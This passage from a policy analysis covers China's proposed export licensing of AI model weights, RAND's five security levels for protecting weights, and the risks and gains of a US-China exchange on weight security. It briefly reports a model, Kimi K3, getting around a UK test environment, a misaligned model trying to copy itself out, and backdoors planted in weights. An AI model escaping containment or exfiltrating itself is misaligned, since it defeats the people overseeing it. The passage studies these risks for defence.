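DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, little more than a quarter of the size threshold, and is also below the computation threshold, so only the ranking test could cover it. Artificial Analysis placed the October update second among large open models, but it is unclear whether a list without closed models would count as a global ranking. A model might reach the top ten more easily by number of calls. People's Daily reported that in the week to 15 November, Chinese models together led usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, for the 29th week in a row. With that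 much traffic, some Chinese models well under two trillion parameters probably rank in OpenRouter's top ten. DeepSeek would have to check the current rankings before exporting any core technology it had not published.

### What a developer could still do without much trouble

The ministry answered reporters' questions on the day of the announcement, and ITHome (IT之家) reproduces the Chinese text in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry's criterion is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table applies that principle to a model that meets one of the three tests.

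| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Needs a licence, with automatic approval |
| Serves foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Moves the weights to its own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, and may qualify for automatic approval |
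| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Needs a licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |

In the first two rows, the exclusion covers weights that are already public, whereas the automatic licence covers the act of making them public. The ministry says that automatic licensing would "basically" achieve 即报即出, meaning a company could export as soon as it had filed. Akin, which notes that the ministry has not released all the details, lists automatic approval only for technologies that need a licence, not for banned ones. A company could not use automatic licensing to publish a model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category than important data, because exporting such a model would be banned.

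The draft would require a licence when model files and technical know-how leave the country, but not when foreigners use a hosted model through an app or programming interface. This helps to show that the ministry is trying to control the files and know-how, since denying foreigners the models' abilities would require restricting hosted access too. Foreign rivals could even collect a hosted model's answers and use them for distillation. Yet a company would need a licence to move weights to an overseas server that it owns and runs, where it would still control the file but the file would be stored abroad under foreign law.

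The exemption also gives developers a small reason to keep models closed. A company that serves its model from China needs no export licence, while one that publishes new weights must file an application. As long as approval is automatic, the only difference is paperwork. If officials began to refuse applications, hosting a model would become safer than publishing its weights.

### The registration duty already in force

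One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also applies to exports that were already under way on that date.

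Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the list. The registration form covers the recipient, the end use, the technology's secrecy grade and exports made without a contract, according to ChinaTalk. The last item may be aimed at open releases, since users don't sign a contract to download a free file from a public site. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the registration duty as unsettled.

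Early practice suggests that the rules cover open releases. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. DeepSeek had updated V4.1-Flash, a model far below the size threshold, on 17 October. If it registered that update, it treated the model as possibly covered, presumably because of the model's ranking, but it may have registered some other technology.

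Whatever DeepSeek registered, both companies finished registering within six days of the announcement, so the requirement did little to delay them, but it gave the ministry a record. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision with an interim registration system, and sees this one as a way to collect information before deciding what to license. The ministry similarly says it wants to learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and guard against risks.

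### Guarding assets or gaining oversight and bargaining power

The list of core technology names checkpoints and training methods, which suggests that Beijing regards top weights as assets to guard. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say that the country has gone from relying on imported technology to exporting its own, and that the catalogue must now prevent the outflow of core technologies. ChinaTalk interprets the frontier-model entry as mainly protecting intellectual property, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi tied such protection to national security. The registration duty also covers a Chinese company that passes into foreign hands. Chinese authorities had earlier reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore.

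On the other reading, Beijing wants to know what is leaving and to be able to stop it, but intends to let most releases continue. The proposed automatic licences are the best evidence for this. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, The Straits Times, 2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the outflow of models, but is not doing so. Six days after comments closed, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, opened an admiring article on Chinese open models with Moonshot's release of the full K3.1 Pro weights. The article cited an official count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and praised them for giving developing countries cheap access to advanced abilities. A government preparing to restrict its best weights would be unlikely to choose that message, though newspapers can change their position quickly.

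There is also some evidence that Beijing wants bargaining power. American officials have threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies for distilling American models, and the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) has objected. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. In November 2026 the ministry extended a suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States by two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Different laws cover those materials and the technology catalogue, but the suspension shows that the ministry will relax a control for one country while keeping the right to restore it. The ministry denies that the AI proposal targets any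 country.

The ministry gives safety as its reason for the rules. Safety is a better explanation for the proposed bans on AI systems that write malicious code than for the licence for large models. If a developer can publish a three-trillion-parameter model with automatic approval, criminals can download it too. Safety could justify the licence only if officials were prepared to refuse licences for dangerous models.

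On the evidence so far, the draft rules seem to combine oversight of weights with protection of the know-how behind them. Developers that publish their models would get automatic approval for the weights. They do not usually publish checkpoints and training code, so those would normally stay in China or need a licence to leave. However, the ministry also proposes automatic approval for joint research based on foreign resources, and how much know-how could leave that way depends on details it has not published.

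Continued open releases this autumn do not help much to choose between the readings, because the licence requirement is not yet in force. Better tests will come later:

- If the final catalogue drops automatic approval for open releases, or limits it to smaller models, the asset reading becomes much more likely.
- A refusal or long delay for a model that meets the tests would show that "automatic" approval has exceptions. The reason would matter too, since a refusal over hacking ability would point to safety more than to protecting an asset.
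- If Beijing suspends the AI controls in return for an American concession, as it might in a trade deal, the bargaining reading gains support.
- Rules on how developers must store unreleased weights, who may copy them and what happens after a leak would be direct evidence that the state wants to guard them.

In July Webster suggested watching for two other signs: previously open developers keeping their flagships closed, and open models with limits required by the government. Something like each has since happened, but neither is decisive. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights the day after comments closed, but it had also kept its best models closed in the spring, before Reuters reported the meetings. Moonshot and Tencent removed hacking material from training, but they could have done so to protect their own reputations. Stronger evidence would be several developers closing their flagships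 at once without a shared commercial reason. DeepSeek's promised V4.1-Pro is worth watching because the company has published its main models so far, and the larger version may exceed two trillion parameters.

### An export licence does not stop a thief

An export licence binds the owner of the technology, but it doesn't stop a spy from copying a weight file from a server in Hangzhou. A company can also register every export correctly while leaving its servers badly protected. The proposal is therefore much stronger evidence that Beijing wants a say over what Chinese companies send abroad than that it wants help in preventing theft.

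The draft rule could still create some demand for weight security. A licence requirement keeps a file in China only if nobody can steal it, and a foreign buyer who has been refused a legal copy has more reason to try. Developers might also worry about being blamed if a restricted checkpoint turned up abroad, because they would have to convince the ministry that the file was stolen, not exported without permission. Good access records, which are part of weight security, would help them do so. These are inferences from how the rule would work, not motives that the ministry has stated.

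The strength of that demand depends on how officials use the rule. If they approved every licence automatically, an open developer could keep publishing its weights soon after launch. If they started refusing licences, weights that would have become public within weeks might need protection for as long as they remained valuable.

The draft could also directly affect an exchange with the United States, because it would require a licence to export some AI tools for finding software flaws. Defenders use these tools as well as attackers, so a Chinese company might need permission to show an American partner how it tests the servers that hold its weights. By contrast, the ministry proposes automatic approval for technology that companies export while helping to set international standards. It also says it supports dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control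 over it. Work on common standards for protecting weights would fit the ministry's position better than sharing tools would.

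## Sorting security knowledge by what it reveals

A thief learns almost nothing from the rule that a data centre should have guards, but a lot from the guards' schedule. Both are knowledge about securing weights, so a decision to share all such knowledge with China, or to withhold all of it, would be wrong about one of them. Deciding case by case requires terms for how strong a defence is and which attackers it should stop. The usual terms come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

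### RAND's five attackers and five levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at companies that build the most capable models and six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each class has a matching security level (SL), so a developer at SL3 can probably withstand the third class and the two below it.

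| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Largest operation in the class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
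| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The figures in the last column, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, are rough. A disgruntled employee does not have $1 million to spend on a theft, but RAND puts insiders in the third class because they start with access that outsiders lack and because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate.

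RAND placed each defence at the lowest level that needs it. If only the two strongest classes of attacker could plausibly carry out an attack, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks fit that description. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 developer also has every defence listed for SL1 to SL3.

Some of the defences control where copies of the weights may exist, who may use them and through what software, and how staff monitor that use. Others protect the rest of the company's network, its buildings and its supply of hardware and software. RAND also lists ways to vet and train employees, test the defences by hiring experts to break in, and stop customers from reconstructing a model from its answers. From SL3 upwards, a developer needs independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at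 SL4 and eight at SL5.

The upper levels are much less certain than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions reflect this uncertainty. A system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while someone could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of its attackers. RAND also presents its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not a formal standard, so there is no official SL3 certificate.

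### What others have published since

In March 2025 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force set out to turn the highest level, SL5, into a real standard. Its members include security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, came out a year later and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, a public catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency, so it lists only what SL5 requires beyond existing practice.

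The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, only smaller groups of machines, called "weight enclaves", have direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each enclave sits in one building, runs only code that the developer has tested and approved, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and says that the defences against it largely overlap with those against states. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

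Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, claims that proven technology is now enough to build an SL5 facility. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's new design is for inference (running a finished model) and allows only fixed software, few connections and little physical access. A laboratory must also train models and let researchers examine them, which requires far more freedom.

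Policy writers have also adopted RAND's levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require companies to tell their own government how they protect weights, and expects companies near the top of the scale to need help from intelligence agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest level. For developers writing their own policies, the AI evaluation organisation METR offers a free template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the European Union's code of practice.

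It is much harder to find out what the leading American laboratories can withstand. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that nobody states this publicly. She estimates that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in or after April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. Both estimates come from outside the companies. The Task Force's timetable is consistent with them, since laboratory staff would be unlikely to help plan for SL5 in 2028 or 2029 if their employers already had it.

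The newsletter also mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is different from copying its weights, so the incident is weak evidence about weight security, though it is better evidence that a contractor can be the weak point in an otherwise well-defended company.

### Four classes of knowledge

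For an exchange, knowledge about securing model weights falls into four classes: published principles and standards, methods still under research, ways to prove that weights are protected without revealing how, and facts about particular sites. This division is an inference from the published work, not RAND's own.

A single defence can involve all four. RAND recommends limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because a weight file is enormous and a model's answers are small. If the file has size $S$, a thief needs a fraction $f$ of it, and data can leave at a rate $r$, then the theft takes at least

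$$T = \frac{fS}{r}.$$

At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years. A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy can still work well and even part of a model may be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's actual size. Copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years.

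Anybody can read this rule and do the arithmetic without getting any closer to stealing the weights, so it belongs to the first class. Working within the limit is partly a research problem. For example, Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know how a laboratory could train one model across several sites if large transfers had to travel on encrypted disks. A method for convincing a foreign inspector that the limit exists, without showing the rest of the network, belongs to the third class. The fourth class contains the actual limit at one data centre, any connection it does not cover, and the amount of traffic that sets off an alarm.

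Published principles and standards include keeping few copies of the weights, requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and giving researchers software that lets them use a model without reading the whole file. The SL5 draft adds that data sent between sites should pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it.

The most important **method under research** is confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory while a model is in use. A computer has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them, and normally anyone who controls the computer can then copy them. In confidential computing, a protected part of the processor creates the key and never releases it. That part runs only approved code, which decrypts the weights, calculates the answer and sends out only the answer.

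RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technique was important, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on a separate general-purpose chip for part of the protection, and commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks on the hardware. Approved operations that are harmless alone can also leak data when combined.

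One of the two remedies that Thiergart and colleagues find promising is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design involving Huawei's Ascend AI processors that does not require trust in the general-purpose chip. An American draft standard thus already draws on published work involving Chinese hardware, and an exchange about such methods could go both ways.

**Ways to prove protection.** A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues cite research that applies such proofs to models in use. They also suggest that third parties could check a developer's security without access to the weights, much as inspectors check nuclear sites.

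Both kinds of check are seriously limited, because it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a particular defence is in place than that the weights as a whole are safe. A proof about one server doesn't cover a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, and RAND lists forgotten copies among the routes to theft.

**Site-specific facts** include floor plans, the rules that trigger an alarm, and lists of weaknesses the developer has found but not fixed. RAND wants many of them hidden even from employees. At SL3, most staff should not know which files are decoys planted to catch intruders. At SL4, the company should have monitoring systems that most staff cannot see and should treat important details of its weight security as sensitive. It would make little sense to give a foreign government information that a company hides from its own engineers.

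An unpublished flaw in a widely used product belongs here too, although it is not specific to one site. RAND expects an SL4 security team to be able to find such flaws. Describing one to a rival could endanger every organisation that uses the product.

### Applying four tests of risk

Bucknall and colleagues propose four questions about any joint work on AI safety: whether it could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival's AI in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in something the two sides build together. They apply these questions to broad areas of research. The table extends their reasoning to the four classes, so its ratings are inferences.

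| Class | Advances AI generally | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and standards | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |
| Methods under research | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ways to prove protection | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Site-specific facts | Very low | High if they lead to a theft | Very high | Very high |

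The first column hardly separates the classes, because locking a door or encrypting a file does not make a model more capable. The second column is more complicated. Work on confidential computing may involve details of how advanced processors are built, which could help a rival design better ones. Site-specific facts would advance a rival's AI only by helping the rival steal a model, which is what the United States fears.

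Standards look safest because writing them mostly means putting shared knowledge into a common form. Bucknall and colleagues regard misuse of the process as the exception, but they note that governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests, and give the example of Chinese actors who pushed telecommunications standards that favoured them. In weight security, a partner could press for a weak requirement that it knows how to defeat, though American developers could still exceed the standard.

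Proofs of protection raise a different difficulty, because an inspector who comes to check one claim may also notice which processors and security systems a data centre uses. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector of weight security could similarly use instruments that record only one kind of measurement. Limiting what the inspector learns would be harder indoors, where the inspector can look around.

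A partner could also build a secret flaw into a checking method and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This works for a method that remains secure when everybody understands it, but not for an alarm rule, which an intruder can avoid triggering once he knows it.

Their proposal for weights, which they call "secure weight infrastructure standards", stays within the three safer classes. It covers joint work on high-level standards and cryptography, ways for third parties to verify security, and common specifications for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold keys. The proposal is conditional on developers keeping their actual defences confidential and on the work revealing no weaknesses in existing systems.

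As a precedent, they cite international standards for cryptography, which countries developed together while keeping their own implementations private. The comparison works well for encryption, where everybody can know the method because security depends on a secret key. It is weaker for a data centre, whose security also depends on guards, employees and software with undiscovered flaws. The proposal is only a paragraph long and does not explain how an inspection would work, so it supports exploring shared standards more than it supports any particular scheme.

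### Checking what the rival can already find

Before refusing to share something, an American official should ask whether China could already download it. For principles and standards, the answer is nearly always yes. RAND's report describes its recommended measures level by level, down to suggested limits on data leaving a network. The SL5 draft is also public, and it describes gaps in current processors. Refusing to discuss these documents with Chinese engineers would not keep the contents from them.

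Research methods include both public information, such as academic papers, and private information, such as a chip maker's unreleased designs. Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to talk to chip makers early because new security features take years to develop. Those conversations would reveal what future processors can and cannot protect, so they are much more sensitive than a published paper on the same technique.

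The basic mathematics behind proofs of protection is public, but a tested procedure for checking a rival's weight security may not exist yet. If the two countries developed one together, both would learn it at the same time. Most site-specific facts fail the test, except those anyone can see from the street.

The test has to cover what people would say in a meeting as well as the documents they would bring. RAND expects an SL4 security team to have about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers. If one of those ten explained a public standard to a foreign colleague, she might mention something the standard doesn't include, such as which measure had failed in practice.

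Even an opinion about public security measures can be informative. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which contributed most to security. A laboratory that has tested the measures may know which matter most for its own systems. If it told a rival which five of a hundred published measures it relied on, the rival would learn where to concentrate, even though it could already have read about all hundred.

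### When harmless pieces add up

The best objection to sorting knowledge item by item is that several harmless facts can reveal a lot when combined. Suppose an attacker has ten yes-or-no questions about a data centre, and the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. Each answer the attacker learns halves the number that remain, so eight answers leave only four combinations, even though none of the eight may have seemed worth protecting.

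Public standards can make the problem worse. If a laboratory announced that it met SL3 but not SL4, anybody with RAND's report could list the measures it probably lacked. The list would contain some mistakes, because companies can reach the same level of protection in different ways, but it would give an attacker a good place to start. That may be one reason laboratories do not publish their levels. It would therefore be riskier for each side to state its level than for them to discuss at length what the levels should require.

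RAND partly agrees with a possible argument for sharing security knowledge, that good security should survive disclosure. At SL3, it wants the experts who test a system to see its design and code, on the assumption that a real attacker may have them too. But it still tells SL4 developers to keep the details secret. Even when a system's security doesn't depend on secrecy, secrecy can make an attack slower and more expensive.

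The objection does not rule out sharing principles that are already public, since an attacker can combine those without help. It does mean that a reviewer should judge each new disclosure together with everything the other side already has, including public documents and earlier answers, because a fact that was safe to share in an early meeting may be unsafe to share after several more.

It also matters who attends these discussions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that algorithmic insights can leak in a brief conversation, and their main remedy is to limit how many people know a whole secret. The same remedy suits site-specific facts, because a weakness that took months to find may need only one sentence to explain. An engineer who works on standards and has never seen a laboratory's alarm rules cannot reveal them by accident.

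## Estimating what China would gain

China could gain three things from an exchange of weight-security knowledge. Its developers could better protect the weights they keep secret now and prepare to keep more weights secret in future. They, or the Chinese state, could also learn how American laboratories defend themselves. Open releases make protection less valuable today, but they have much less effect on the value of preparing and none on the value of learning about American defences. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of these gains, so any judgement of their size is an inference.

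### Protecting the weights that are secret now

Two hypothetical developers each finish training a model every four months. The open developer publishes each model a month after training ends, and the closed developer never publishes. The table counts the months in a year when a theft would harm each developer, depending on what the thief might take.

| What the thief might take | Open developer | Closed developer |
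|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 3 | 12 |
| Finished weights, or a checkpoint from the last two months of training | 9 | 12 |
| Any of these, or training data, code and practice tasks | 12 | 12 |

Counting months treats them all as equally costly, which they aren't. A better measure is the thief's head start, meaning the time until anybody can download an equally good model. Someone who steals the open developer's finished weights gets a head start of at most a month, and half a month on average. The developer holds such weights for only a quarter of the year, so a theft on a random day gives an average head start of

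$$\frac{3}{12} \times 0.5 \text{ months} = 0.125 \text{ months},$$

or about four days. Now suppose that a model as good as the closed developer's becomes downloadable six months after training ends. The closed developer's newest model is two months old on average, so a theft on a random day gives a head start of four months, which is 32 times as long. For finished weights, the open developer has much less at stake than the count of three months against twelve suggests.

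The six-month figure is an assumption, and it would be far too long for Qwen4-Max, whose coding scores were no better than those of models anyone could already download. The calculation also omits anything a developer never publishes. If Moonshot still has the version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking abilities, a thief who took it would keep a lead until somebody published an equally capable model. A state that watches a developer closely would also try to steal the weights just as training ends, when the head start is longest, rather than on a random day.

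Neither measure covers tampering. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant a back door, a hidden flaw that they can exploit later. Open developers have particular reason to fear this, because if an attacker changes the file before release, everyone who downloads it gets the altered copy. Many of the measures that stop people from copying weights, such as strict limits on who can reach the file, also stop people from changing it. An open developer could therefore want good weight security even if it had no interest in secrecy.

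DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would gain little at present if secrecy were the only benefit. ByteDance would probably gain the most because it keeps its best models closed. Alibaba has had more to protect since it withheld its flagship in November.

### Keeping the option to close later

A laboratory that publishes everything today may later want to stop, or be ordered to. In July 2026, Huang and Li reported in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that Chinese officials were considering making laboratories delay public releases if a review found sensitive technology in a model. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had discussed a tiered system at a round table, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under their proposal, developers would only have to file a notice for basic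 open-source tools, but they would be barred from releasing the most sensitive models publicly or allowed to release them only within China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also treats tiers as a possibility, not a settled policy.

Dangerous abilities could push Beijing the same way. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites Charles Li, an analyst at the cyber research organisation TeamT5, who says Beijing increasingly sees advanced hacking abilities as strategic assets.

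Release policies can also move towards openness. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) describes how Baidu gave up its closed strategy and began publishing the weights of some flagship models. By spring 2026, Baidu was selling ERNIE 5.0 as a closed product. A company that changes course this often cannot base its security plans on its current release policy.

Security takes time to build, so preparation is useful even before anyone decides to stop releasing weights openly. A company can change passwords in an afternoon, but the special buildings and hardware in the SL5 draft would take years. If Beijing suddenly ordered laboratories to keep their best models secret, the laboratories would have valuable weights on servers not designed to protect them.

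A rough calculation shows how much an exchange might help. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an open developer will close its flagships within the next few years, and that knowledge from an exchange would let it finish its defences three months sooner. The exchange would then shorten the time it holds a secret flagship without adequate protection by an average of $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ months. Both inputs are guesses. The estimate includes only the time an exchange saves, rather than the full benefit of good security, because the developer could read RAND's recommendations without any exchange.

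The Chinese state would gain more, because one order could stop several laboratories from releasing their weights openly. A rule that limited models to domestic use might be especially hard to enforce. If a laboratory gave its weights to a hundred Chinese companies, a thief could target the one with the worst security. Beijing would need to know how to protect weights in many ordinary data centres as well as in a few good laboratories.

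Developers can also release a model in stages instead of publishing its weights at once or keeping them closed. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described the release of GLM-5.3 as "staged". A staged release lets outsiders test or use a model before everyone can download it, but each extra stage lengthens the period in which the weights are worth stealing. If more Chinese developers staged their releases, they would need better weight security even if they kept releasing open weights.

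### Learning how American laboratories defend themselves

Chinese defenders could save money and time by learning which measures American laboratories had tried and found useless, and Chinese intelligence officers could use the same information to plan a theft. Neither use depends on whether Chinese developers publish their own models.

An American government advisory gives some reason to think that Chinese companies already study American defences. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens from American models. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across many providers, switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one, and checked the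 quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

These accusations come from one side of a dispute, and they concern distillation, not the theft of weights. Knowing how a laboratory spots suspicious customers would not show a thief how to break into its servers. But the accused include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which publish their best models. If the accusations are even partly right, a developer can give away its own weights and still try to get around an American company's defences.

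How much China learned would depend on what the exchange covered. Details of how one laboratory's alarms work could be worth more to Chinese intelligence than all the protection Chinese developers gained. For an open developer with few secrets, such details might be the main reason to take part.

### Chinese companies' promises rarely mention weights

If Chinese developers badly wanted better weight security, their public commitments should partly reflect that. These commitments are easy to misread in translation because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the meaning of "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents is ambiguous, and urges caution about the belief that Chinese and Western concerns have converged.

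Three different protections can go by the same name. Weight security prevents people from copying the model, data protection prevents them from reading what customers typed into it, and misuse prevention makes it harder for users to do harm with it. Moonshot was trying to prevent misuse when it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. This did nothing to protect the weights from being copied, and Moonshot then released them publicly.

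According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary. The commitments closely resembled those that 16 companies from several countries had made at an AI summit in Seoul that May.

But the two sets of promises differ on weights. At Seoul the companies agreed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The expanded Chinese version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), never mentions weights. In it, companies promise to protect training data from poisoning (deliberate contamination), encrypt business data, control access to trade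 secrets and users' information, regularly run penetration tests on their infrastructure, and have an emergency response plan.

Model weights would be harder to steal from a developer that kept all these promises, although preventing such theft is not a stated aim. The infrastructure tests matter most, because an intruder who reaches the servers could take either customer records or a model. But unlike the Seoul text, the promises do not specifically cover theft of a model by staff. They are therefore stronger evidence of interest in general cybersecurity than in weight security.

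Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It promised there to protect unreleased weights, and has since published some of the strongest open models. Publishing them does not break the promise, which covers a model only until its release.

Developers' safety policies suggest a similar gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security among the elements they share. The 12 include companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed a published framework for each of five American developers, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since written a framework with Concordia AI for managing the risks of open-weight models. Companies can protect their weights without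 publishing a policy, so the lack of one is better evidence about a company's public commitments than about its actual security.

ByteDance's documents should be the most informative, because the company has closed models to protect. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, published the *Generative AI Security White Paper* (2025), which groups the risks under regulatory compliance, data privacy and generative AI security. The paper is meant for customers, who care more about their own data than about ByteDance's weights, so it is weak evidence of how ByteDance guards its models. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. That may show growing concern about AI risks, but not necessarily about theft.

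### Known failures and official concern

Known security failures at Chinese AI companies give only indirect evidence of how much they need better protection for model weights. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing users' chat histories and secret keys. That was mainly a failure of data protection, although an intruder can sometimes use stolen keys to reach other systems. A few months earlier, ByteDance had confirmed that it dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of one of its models. This case is closer to weight security because it involved an insider who could affect a model during training. Neither was a known theft of weights, and two cases are too few to show whether Chinese companies are less secure than American ones.

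In a third incident, in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This did not show any weakness in Moonshot's own servers, but it gives Moonshot reason to ask what the same model could reach inside the company.

Chinese official guidance has paid more attention to such dangers over time. Özcan and colleagues observe that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The second version of the national governance framework acknowledged the misuse of open-source models. A Carnegie Endowment analysis in October 2025 called this a significant development, although the proposed countermeasure was vague.

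The third version, which TC260 published in September 2026, lists stolen weights, altered models and hijacked training runs among the possible results of flaws or back doors in chips, scheduling software and computing networks. This is the clearest sign that Chinese standards officials regard weight theft as a real risk. But the passage is about weak infrastructure, and a trusted employee could steal weights without exploiting any of these flaws. The framework also isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick.

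Huang and Li's sources said officials had also asked leading laboratories how to safeguard their proprietary technology. The officials worried that adversaries might use shared technology against China, and that open releases and research papers might expose technical secrets. One of Reuters' sources said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. Such a law could make companies take security more seriously, but it would not give them the expertise to protect model weights.

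Chinese experts describe a need broader than weight protection. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, states that AI defences are still at an exploratory stage and that industry urgently needs a systematic framework. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾堃, 张钰歆 and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the understanding of language-model risks as fragmented and governance as slow to catch up. Both works cover AI risk as a whole, so they are better evidence of demand for general security knowledge than of demand for weight protection. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Weight theft may be an example, since Chinese experts can accept that it is a risk and still put other risks first.

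The evidence points to modest Chinese demand for protecting proprietary technology in general. That demand grew during 2026 and comes more from the state than from developers. An American negotiator should not assume that Chinese laboratories are eager for advice on guarding weights.

### Reasons to decline American help

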